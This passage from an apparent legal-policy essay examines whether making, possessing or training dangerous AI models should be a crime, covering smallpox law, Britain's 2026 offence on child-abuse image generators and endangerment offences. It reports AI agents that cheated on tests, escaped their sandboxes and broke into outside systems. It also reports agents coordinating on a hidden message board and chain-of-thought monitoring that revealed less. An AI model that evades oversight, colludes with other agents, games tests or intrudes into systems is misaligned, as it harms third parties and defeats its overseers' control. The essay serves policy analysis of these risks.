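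For smallpox, Congress gave up the purpose test almost completely. Since 2004, section 175c of *Title 18* has made it a crime to knowingly produce, acquire or possess the virus, except in work done by or under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. A scientist who kept a sample for vaccine research without that authority would commit the same offence as a terrorist who kept one. The minimum sentence is 25 years, rising to 30 for anyone who uses the virus or threatens to use it.

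Congress found that there was "no legitimate reason" for a private person or company to have the smallpox virus without government authorisation. Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, and only two official repositories hold the virus for research. But Congress had trouble defining the virus. Its definition includes any derivative with more than 85 per cent of the virus's gene sequence, and four years later lawyers at the US Department of Justice (2008) wrote a formal opinion for the health department on what the definition covered.

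American law also lets the government act against the material without prosecuting the holder. Under section 176, it can seize a biological agent that has no apparent peaceful justification, and in an emergency it can seize and destroy one without a warrant. It must then justify the forfeiture at a hearing, but only on the balance of probabilities. Under section 177, it can obtain an injunction against developing or keeping such an agent, which the holder can defeat by proving a peaceful purpose. For AI, powers like these may be more useful than a possession offence, since a court could order a company to secure or delete a model without deciding whether anyone should go to prison.

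### The case for punishing possession

The argument for such offences has four premises: the possible harm is very grave, little time passes between possessing the thing and causing the harm, few people have an innocent reason to possess it, and the authorities will get no later chance to intervene.

Smallpox meets all four conditions. An outbreak could kill a great many people. Someone who has the virus can release it within minutes, whereas someone with fertiliser must first build a bomb, and the police may catch him while he does. Almost nobody outside the two repositories needs the virus. Once people are infected, the state can treat and isolate them but cannot recall the virus.

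The gravity of the harm gives the state a reason to act before it happens. The law of attempt would come too late, because the interval before the harm is short and the state has no later chance to prevent it. Few people hold such things innocently, so a ban restricts little liberty. People also kill with kitchen knives, and can do so in seconds, but nearly every household has several, so the law usually punishes carrying them in public rather than owning them.

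The Northern Irish judge Lord MacDermott, whom the UK Supreme Court quotes in *Copeland*, saw the offence in the 1883 Act as a compromise for cases in which a guilty mind is the real evil but is inherently hard to prove. Prosecutors would have the same difficulty in telling the attacker from the defender. But a rule that makes conviction easier where evidence is weak also makes it easier to convict the innocent, so difficulty of proof deserves less weight than the four premises.

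### Objections, and some replies

The English legal scholar Andrew Ashworth thinks many possession offences based on risk are unfair. One of his objections, as Lee explains, is that criminal law normally punishes acts, while possession can be a mere state of affairs. Punishing someone for not getting rid of a thing also imposes a duty to protect other people from it, which he thinks needs a strong justification.

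The objection about acts is weak against a developer, which spends months making the weights. Ashworth's own reasoning also supports the duty. Lee reports Ashworth's view that a person who unknowingly creates a danger then has a duty to stop it from spreading, which describes the generalist's position well. Ashworth also accepts possession offences that require proof of a further intention and those aimed at a failure to safeguard a dangerous object. An offence of storing a dangerous model carelessly would be of the second kind, and it could apply to a developer with good intentions.

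A. P. Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who write on the limits of criminal law, worry about blaming one person for what another later chooses to do. If a thief steals weights and uses them to attack a hospital, the attack is the thief's wrong. To hold the developer responsible for it, the state must show that the developer was somehow involved, such as by helping or encouraging the thief. A law on secure storage largely avoids this difficulty because it blames the developer for its own carelessness, but a ban on possession also applies to a developer whose security is excellent. The objection does not apply where the harm would come from an accident or from the model's own behaviour during testing, because no other person's choice comes between the developer and the harm.

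The American philosopher Douglas Husak would allow offences of risk only if the risk is substantial, the offence actually reduces it, and the state could punish the ultimate harm directly. The accused must also be at fault in relation to that harm, and not merely know that he has the object. A state may plainly punish mass harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon. But if anyone can download equally capable weights, prosecuting one more holder reduces the risk very little. The fault requirement would also protect the developer of a general-purpose model if it had taken reasonable care and did not know what the model could do.

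Dubber (2001), in *Policing Possession*, is more worried about how police use these offences. He counted 153 of them in New York law, and they accounted for one in five prison and jail sentences the state's courts imposed in 1998. In his view, possession had replaced vagrancy as the charge police used for removing people they considered undesirable, because it was easy to detect and prove and carried much longer sentences. He compares the result to hazardous waste regulation in which human beings are the waste.

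A frontier developer with a large legal department is unlikely to be treated this way. The tuner might be, especially if the police could search any programmer's computer for forbidden weights. Dubber's comparison also suggests a reply for large companies, which is that regulating a dangerous file as hazardous waste is reasonable as long as the rules apply to the file and the company's handling of it, and do not treat the engineers as criminals. *Inchoate criminality* examines possession offences alongside attempt and preparation and rejects blanket scepticism about all three, but it does not follow that a particular possession offence is better than a civil rule.

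### How far weights resemble a pathogen

Model weights and pathogens are both easy to copy. A laboratory can grow a large stock of virus from a small sample, and anyone with a storage device can duplicate a file exactly. Both can leave a building through theft or carelessness, and the holder may not notice because it still has its own copy. Once many people have copies, no authority can be sure of recovering them all. These similarities support a duty to store weights securely as soon as they exist.

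Smallpox and a stolen model are less alike in what must happen before they cause harm. Smallpox spreads from person to person by itself, but a stolen model needs suitable chips, and usually somebody to direct it, before it does anything. If the model is very large, the thief may have to rent computing from a firm that could notice. That might leave a later chance to intervene, but not if the model is small enough to run on equipment that people already own.

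AI models differ from pathogens most in their range of legitimate uses. Congress could say that private companies had no legitimate reason to hold smallpox, but it could not say the same of a model that writes software, answers medical questions and finds flaws in computer systems so that their owners can repair them. A ban on possessing such a model would also take away its harmless uses. Narrow models are easier to treat like pathogens, and Britain has created an offence of possessing AI models made to generate images of child sexual abuse.

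That makes section 175(b) a better precedent than section 175c for most models, but the section's purpose test works less well for weights. The type and quantity of a germ are evidence of what the holder wants it for. The number of copies of a model's weights shows almost nothing about purpose, because one copy is enough for research, business or an attack. The type of model also shows little when the same ability is useful to both attackers and defenders. A court would have to look at the surrounding facts, such as who could use the model, what the company had trained it on, and whether the company had kept the safeguards.

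### The four developers

The attacker would be guilty under every version, but liability could begin at different times. An offence of possessing a capable model would apply only once the model had the capability. An offence modelled on the American words "develops" and "for use as a weapon" could apply as soon as the attacker began training for that purpose.

An offence of simple possession would make the defender equally guilty unless the statute exempted it or it had a licence. An offence of possession with intent to attack would not cover it. Under a purpose test it should be acquitted, but much depends on who has to prove the purpose. The prosecution must prove under section 175(b) that the possession was unjustified. Under the 1883 Act, the defender would have to prove its lawful object once the prosecution had established suspicion, and a company that collects tools for breaking into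 networks can easily look suspicious.

Until the generalist learns what its model can do, an offence that requires knowledge of the capability would not apply to it, unless the court inferred acceptance from a failure to test, as in *Warner*. Once it knows, it still has an ordinary commercial purpose, but a court applying a purpose test would probably ask whether that purpose justified keeping this model in these conditions. Strong security and limits on access would help its case. If it left the weights poorly protected after learning of the capability, it might lose the defence, as the young man in Coventry would have if he had been reckless about injuring his neighbours.

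The tuner may be acting only out of curiosity. *Copeland* suggests that curiosity can be a sufficient reason, but *Riding* suggests that a court might ask whether a less dangerous model would have satisfied it. An offence of simple possession would have a stranger result if the published weights could already break into networks. The tuner would be guilty as soon as they downloaded the weights, before any further training, and so would everyone else who had knowingly downloaded the same file.

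## The British offence of making or possessing an AI generator of child abuse images

In April 2026 the British Parliament made it a crime to build or keep one narrow class of AI model, even if nobody ever uses it. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates the offence for England and Wales by adding sections 46A to 46C to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Sections 73 and 74 do much the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

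The law targets people who take an existing image model and train it further on pictures of child abuse, or on pictures of one particular child. According to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), some of them make large profits by selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Making or possessing the images was already illegal, but making or possessing the tuned models was not, so police who found such a model on a laptop could not charge its owner for having it. IWF (2026) found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

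### What the offence covers

It is an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. This definition avoids the doubt about whether model weights can be a "record" under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000.

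Tuning a model can therefore be a crime in itself. The offence is complete once the tuned model exists, and someone the police stop partway through the tuning could be guilty of attempt.

The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 also uses the phrase "made or adapted for use", in its definition of an offensive weapon. That definition covers articles made or adapted for injuring people, such as flick knives, and any other article, such as a kitchen knife, that the person carrying it intends to use to injure somebody. Section 46A has no equivalent of the second category. Someone who downloads an ordinary image model, planning to make abuse images with it, does not yet possess a generator, because nobody made or adapted the model for that purpose. The possessor's intent is also irrelevant once a model has been tuned to make such images, so someone who keeps one out of curiosity does possess a generator.

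The maximum sentence for this offence is five years' imprisonment. Section 77 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets a maximum of ten years for people who provide or help to run an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. The maximum is higher where the prosecution must prove a plan to cause harm, as it is in the American law on biological agents.

### Defences, internet companies and directors

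The accused has to prove the defences. A person charged with possession has a defence if someone sent him the generator without his asking and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if he did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. The second defence is demanding, since a man who downloads a file with a suggestive name from an abuse forum has cause to suspect, even if he never opens it. A person charged with making or adapting a generator cannot plead ignorance, presumably because it is hard to make something for a purpose without knowing the purpose.

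Further defences protect people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, members of the intelligence agencies, and people working on online safety for Ofcom, the communications regulator. The offence has no defence of having a "legitimate reason", although the same Act gives that defence to people accused of possessing certain pornographic images. It also has no general defence for research or journalism, unlike section 58, which now has one.

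The rules are more lenient for internet companies. A company that only carries a user's file across a network commits no offence. A company that stores files for its users, such as a model-sharing site, also commits no offence if it did not know that a file was a generator and promptly removed it or blocked access on finding out. The section does not require the company to search its servers.

When a company commits the offence, its directors, managers and similar officers are also guilty if they consented to it or connived at it (roughly, knowingly let it happen), but not if they were merely careless. An engineer who tuned the model could be guilty in his own right for adapting it. British nationals and companies are also liable for what they do abroad, so a firm cannot escape the offence by renting chips in another country.

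### Permission to test

The offence makes it legally risky to test a suspicious model. A tester has to possess the model, and can no longer plead ignorance after discovering that it is a generator. Running it also produces images that are themselves illegal. A charity or an AI company could argue that it was trying to prevent crime, but it would have to prove that in court afterwards.

The bill originally dealt with this by letting ministers authorise tests of suspected generators. In November 2025 the government proposed a wider power, which also covers offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said that existing law blocked companies from testing whether AI could produce such material, or exposed them to significant legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed. According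 to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords that testers who created illegal images during their work could face prosecution.

Sections 111 and 112 allow the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The regulations can cover checks on whether somebody has built a model to produce illegal material, and tests of whether an ordinary model can produce it. The Secretary of State can impose conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation, and the regulations can make breaking those conditions punishable by a fine. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), named AI developers and the IWF among the likely testers. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it gives testers no defence until ministers make regulations and both Houses of Parliament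 approve them.

Legislators who wanted to ban possession of other dangerous models would need a similar scheme to permit testing. An offence of possessing any model that can break into networks would apply to the outside bodies that tested Mythos Preview as well as to anyone who stole it. The permissions would have to be ready before the offence took effect, or testing would stop just as the law gave developers a new reason to want it.

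### Commencement and prosecutions

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* did not take effect when the Act became law on 29 April 2026. Under section 255, most of the Act starts on dates that the Secretary of State chooses. The first regulations brought only some provisions into force, on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's guide for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August the official text still marked sections 72 to 74 as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Other offences in the Act began on 6 November, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). Section 72 may also have started since August. News reports show no prosecutions under section 46A so far.

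Anyone who tuned a model before the offence takes effect will have to delete it by then, since keeping it counts as possession.

A recent Chinese case shows how courts can convict developers without an offence like Britain's. *“Training” an AI Model to Output Obscene Images for Profit* (*Legal Daily*, 2026) describes the trial of six people in Yuyao who had turned a general AI model into a paid service for pornographic chat and pictures. They did this partly by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The service produced more than 370,000 still pictures and took in only about $24,000. The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court held that the users had acted within a framework the defendants built and controlled. It convicted all six of producing obscene material for profit and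 sentenced them to between three and four years in prison.

The leader had the idea in July 2024 and the service opened in January 2025, but the convictions were based on the pictures it later produced. An offence worded like section 46A, but covering obscene images in general, could have applied before the launch, once the group had adapted the model. Their use of instructions as well as code would probably have made no difference, because under that wording a "thing" includes a service.

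### Two image models

Suppose a man downloads a published image model and tunes it on several hundred abuse images. He commits the offence by adapting the model, even if he never generates an image with it, and continues to commit it for as long as he keeps the model. If he sells a copy, he has supplied a generator and the buyer possesses one. The training images are almost conclusive evidence of his purpose. Possessing them is also a serious crime, so he was already guilty of one before he began tuning the model. The new offence is therefore most useful for prosecuting the buyer, who may never have held any of the training images, and a maker who has deleted them.

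The offence is harder to prove if the defendant tunes the model on ordinary photographs of a neighbour's child, because a parent might tune a model on similar photographs to make birthday cards. The prosecution would need messages, captions or test pictures to show what the model was for.

Suppose a company sells a general image model with filters meant to block illegal requests, and some users find wording that gets past the filters. Users who make abuse images commit the older offences, but the company does not commit the new one, because it made the model to produce pictures of all kinds. This is still true if the company's own tests reveal the weakness, since knowing that people can misuse a model is different from making it for that use. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", which is right about this company only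 because the offence depends on the model's purpose. The section contains no exemption for developers, so a company that deliberately tuned a model to make abuse images would commit the offence just as the man at home does.

The same wording leaves out some conduct that many people would want to punish. A company could publish its model's weights without any safeguards, knowing that offenders prefer that model to any other, and still say truthfully that it had made the model for general use. Another could tune a model on adult pornography and ignore that the model depicts children just as readily. A prosecutor might argue that a company which knows what most of its customers want has made the model for them, but section 46A gives a court no test for deciding this.

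Parliament did supply a test of a tool's purpose in a neighbouring offence, which covers tools for making fake intimate pictures of real people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for the police, calls them "nudification tools". Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, a tool counts as made or supplied for that use if a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think it was. The accused has a defence if he proves that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it without the consent of the person shown. The maximum sentence is three years, and possession alone is not an offence. A company that ignored obvious misuse of a general model would be at greater legal risk under this section than under section 46A.

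### Network intrusion and biology

Hardly anybody outside policing and authorised testing has a lawful use for a model tuned to make child abuse images, so a court that knows what the model is for rarely has to ask whether the developer had a good reason to build it. In computer security, by contrast, an attacker and a defender may build identical models. A court could not tell the two developers apart by their training data either, because both would use records of past flaws, which anybody may lawfully hold.

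A similar offence for models that can hack would also be harder to draft. An offence of making a model for use in creating exploits would cover the defender, which writes exploits to prove that a flaw is real. An offence of making a model for use in breaking into networks without permission would cover only the attacker, but it would add little to the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which already punishes people who make hacking tools intending them to be used to commit a crime. Neither version would cover the generalist, even if its model were easy to steal, because it never set out to build hacking skill.

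Banning possession raises a further difficulty, because a security firm that obtained a copy of the attacker's model to study it would be holding something made for a criminal use. Ministers can authorise a handful of organisations to examine image generators, but licensing the many companies and universities that study hacking tools would be a much bigger task.

In biology, a model that predicts which mutations would let a virus evade immunity could help design a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Legislators could ban making such a model to create a weapon, as American law does for biological agents themselves. That ban would cover a terrorist, but not a vaccine laboratory that left the same model's weights on an unprotected server.

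Abuse images are also illegal to possess, so anyone who uses a generator for its intended purpose commits a crime as soon as it produces an image. An exploit is usually lawful to write and keep, and it has no victim until somebody uses it against a system without permission. A virus design is even further from harm, because somebody has to build the organism and release it. An offence of making a model that can produce exploits or virus designs would therefore cover conduct more remote from harm, and it would have to be justified by how many people the eventual attack could hurt.

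The British wording would suit a model tuned for a single criminal task, such as writing ransomware. The rule for companies that store users' files would also transfer easily. A general-purpose model needs a rule about precautions instead. The defence of "all reasonable steps" comes closer to one, since a court applying it could ask how well the company had protected the model's weights and whom it had allowed to use them.

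## Whether a model is dangerous before it is released

A rule about precautions punishes a developer for creating a risk, whatever the developer's purpose. Criminal law already has such offences, called endangerment offences, and German drunk-driving law illustrates the two main kinds. Under section 315c of the German Criminal Code, a drunk driver who endangers somebody's life, health or valuable property faces up to five years in prison. This is a concrete endangerment offence, because the prosecution must prove that a particular person or thing was in danger. Section 316 punishes drunk driving with up to one year in prison, even on an empty road. This is an abstract endangerment offence, because the legislature has decided that drunk driving is generally dangerous, and the court does not ask whether it was dangerous in the particular case. A driver can commit either offence through negligence.

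British health and safety law treats organisations similarly. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London for exposing the public to a risk of legionella from its cooling system. The prosecution did not have to prove that anybody had breathed in the bacteria.

A concrete offence would apply to a developer only if its model had put somebody in danger. An abstract offence of holding a model that can break into defended networks would apply to every developer that held one, so legislators would need good evidence that holding one is generally dangerous. Weights do nothing unless somebody runs them, and an unreleased model can cause harm only if somebody steals it, misuses it from inside the company, loses control of it while training, testing or using it, or builds a more dangerous model with its help.

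### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Like anyone who can fine-tune the model, the thief can also train it to stop refusing requests.

A recent British test gives some idea of what a stolen model could do. From 10 to 13 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had stronger security than the one Mythos Preview broke into in April, and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2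 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing safeguards matter little to the danger of a model being stolen, because a thief would not use them either. The missing security team matters more, since a bank might well notice an intruder within 15 hours. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only after these tests, so the model could already break into a network like this one before its release.

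The evidence that thieves can get hold of an unreleased model's weights is mostly indirect. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, but Meta had already shared them with outside researchers. OpenAI has treated its unreleased weights as a target for theft. In August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework, in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company strengthened the protection and encryption of model weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements.

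A thief might gain only a short lead by stealing a model, which is the best reason to doubt that theft matters much. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those that broke out of its test systems in July. An attacker who waited could then download one for free. But a thief could do a lot of damage even with a short lead, if it came before the owners of vulnerable software had repaired it. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to give defenders time for such repairs, and a theft would have taken that time away.

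### Misuse by insiders

Employees can misuse a model without stealing it. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use versions without safeguards internally, and may let these versions read private code or start training runs. An employee with the right permissions could use such a system to cause harm, either deliberately or by accident through a badly written prompt. Outsiders would have few signs of a problem, because an internal model has no customers to complain and no independent researchers studying it.

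Stix and colleagues are more worried about the company as a whole. A developer that kept its best models to itself and used them to speed up its research might gain economic and political power before governments noticed. Internal controls would offer little protection if the executives in charge of them were misusing the model.

The argument rests more on what insiders could do than on recorded cases. A company knows who its employees are and can log what they ask a model to do, and it has far fewer employees than a popular service has customers. An employee who uses a model to break into a network also commits an ordinary computer crime. The danger from one dishonest engineer is therefore probably small compared with the danger from customers. The danger from executives could be much larger, but only if the company kept a long lead over its competitors.

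### Accidents in training, testing and internal use

The evidence for accidents is much stronger. In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. For many of the tasks the model worked as an agent in a sandbox. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a software store that they could all reach. Two weeks later an agent found a way onto the internet, although OpenAI had meant to block access.

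In July OpenAI gave one of these models a test of hacking skill. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that were stuck shared discoveries through a hidden message board, then looked for answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and credentials. Most of them had already got the correct answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the test would reject it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, about a week after the break-in, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day.

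This accident happened during training and testing, and no customer was involved. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI (2026) describes the other as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. A law that applied only from release would never have covered that prototype.

The Australian case also happened inside the company. In June, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites, including one for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened "during internal training and evaluation". The company discovered the breaches in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address, according to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

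Outside testers have had accidents too. The security firm Irregular asked an OpenAI model to attack a fictional company, without realising that a real website had the same name. Irregular had also connected the test to the internet by mistake, and the model broke into the real site, as OpenAI (2026) reported in August. In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

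OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the latest four "critical" and discovered them only months after they happened. The total is weaker evidence of danger before release than the Hugging Face and Australian cases, because it may include accidents that happened after release. OpenAI's plans for reporting such incidents, as Fortune (2026) described them, covered deployment as well as training and testing, and an accident with a customer's agent is a reason to regulate release.

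Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved a trained model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI's own tests worked in this case, without a legal duty on training. But a model with those faults is also more likely than most to cause an accident inside the company, and that risk remains even if the model is not released.

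None of these accidents was a catastrophe, and serious ones may be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, most of them from training and testing, and found four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four occurred in tests that one outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet. The company's first, much smaller search had missed one of them.

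The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months. The agents at OpenAI came close to a rogue deployment in July, when they ran their own message board and gained full control of one of the company's research clusters.

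Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models the company had in mid-July, including one it used only internally. It found a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company considered such harm less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from internal use. Withholding a model from release may therefore do little to reduce this particular risk.

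METR published its review of that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had seen only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

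If limited capability is the main protection, every training run that produces a more capable model weakens that protection, even if nobody releases the model. This is probably the best argument for having capability trigger legal duties, although doing so requires a way to measure capability.

### Building stronger models

An unreleased model can also cause harm indirectly, by helping its developer build a more dangerous one. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as upstream of release, because the models a company uses for research affect what it can sell later and how soon. Stix and colleagues add that a model secretly pursuing its own aims could do much of this research and gain access to more and more of the company's resources. The developer might then build its next model with the help of a system it wrongly trusted.

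In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

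The main objection is that this danger may come from using a model internally rather than from holding it. A company that trains a model and keeps it in storage does not speed up its research. The harm would also come from the later model, which the company or a regulator could test separately, although a test might miss a flaw that the earlier model had hidden in it. Rules on internal use, such as the waiting periods in some proposals, would deal with most of the danger without a separate duty on training.

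### An invented calculation

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The table compares one year of keeping a model that can break into defended networks with one year of offering it to the public with safeguards. All the numbers are invented, including the assumed costs of $10 billion for a major attack and $50 million for an accident.

| Source of harm | Kept unreleased | Released |
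|---|---|---|
| Theft, then a major attack | 1% × $10bn = $100m | $100m |
| Major attack by an insider | 0.1% × $10bn = $10m | $10m |
| Accident in testing or internal use | 10% × $50m = $5m | $5m |
| Major attack by a customer | none | 4% × $10bn = $400m |
| Total | $115m | $515m |

On these numbers, release more than quadruples the expected harm, but a law that applied only on release would not cover the $115 million a year expected without it. The total harm before release depends on how long the developer keeps the model unreleased. Over six weeks, which is how long Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it, the expected harm would be about $13 million. A company that never releases its model runs the risk for as long as it keeps the weights.

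Nearly all of the $115 million comes from theft. If better security made theft ten times less likely, the total for the unreleased model would fall to $25 million. If theft were five times more likely than the table assumes, the total for the unreleased model would match the table's total for releasing it. A ban on training would remove all of the risk, but also the benefits. If the developer could prevent $200 million of damage by using the model to find flaws in its customers' software, the ban would do more harm than good. Better security would keep that benefit and remove most of the risk.

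The table leaves out the danger of building stronger models. Nobody can usefully quantify that danger without knowing what the next model could do, but for people who fear a loss of control, it may outweigh everything else.

### Is training the problem, or carelessness?

Critics of duties on training can reply that the danger lies in poor security and careless internal use, so the law should regulate those instead. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident gives this argument considerable support. The company ran the test without the safeguards that protect its public products. In later experiments, adding the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached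 Hugging Face.

The response to the attack also supports the critics. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. These steps made the weights much less dangerous but no less capable. An offence of holding a model with that capability would treat the prototype the same after these steps as when it was attacking Hugging Face.

The timing is harder for the critics to explain, because the agents first reached the internet in May, during training. Precautions that became compulsory only at internal use or release would have come too late. Modern training involves letting the model act, often on thousands of tasks, before anyone knows how it will behave. Training also seems to have affected the model's tendencies. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training then reinforced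 it. A better sandbox might have contained the cheating, but it would not have stopped the model from learning it.

Monitoring may also become less reliable. OpenAI's system works largely by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to Fortune, OpenAI found in its own evaluations that Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

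These facts support requiring developers to isolate models, monitor them and protect their weights, starting before training begins. They give much less support to punishing a developer merely for training or keeping a capable model. An abstract endangerment offence could make the same distinction, as German law does by punishing drunk driving but not driving itself. Such an offence could forbid training highly capable agents without isolating them from the internet, even if nothing went wrong.

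A concrete offence would fit the Hugging Face case in one respect, because the prosecution could point to a company whose systems and data had been in danger. Proving fault would be harder. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not understand how significant this was. Perhaps no single person knew enough to be reckless. An offence modelled on health and safety law would avoid this problem, because the prosecution could charge the company itself with exposing others to a risk, as prosecutors did with the Science Museum.

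## What a developer can know and control about a model's capabilities

Prosecutors who charge the company do not have to find one guilty engineer, but that alone does not make the charge fair. Punishing a developer for a dangerous ability would be hard to justify if it could neither foresee the ability nor avoid producing it. A drunk driver knows he has been drinking and could have taken a taxi, but a developer knows much less about what it is making. What a developer can foresee changes during a training run.

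### Forecasts before a run

Before a large training run starts, a developer can predict the model's pretraining loss fairly well. This loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −log *p*, and the overall loss (also called log-perplexity) is the average across tokens. In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50%. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that loss falls reliably as developers add data and computing power, so they can roughly forecast a model's performance from the amounts they use.

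Predicting a particular ability from loss is much harder. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting AI agents' benchmark scores and checked the predictions against past results. Some methods predicted a score directly from computing power or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of strength, such as a rating based on people's preferences between models. All six forecast scores on existing tests, but a regulator may need to know whether a model will do something that no model has done before, in which case there are no earlier scores to extrapolate from.

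OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

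Trends can also break. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier trend would have expected progress that took about seven weeks to take a year.

Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that a developer still knows, before training starts, how much computing it plans to use and what is in its data, and that biological sequences in the data are a sign that the model may acquire biological skills. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, so they should already have forecasts. A developer can therefore usually foresee that its next model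 will be stronger than the last, and roughly in which fields, but not exactly what it will be able to do.

### Tests during a run

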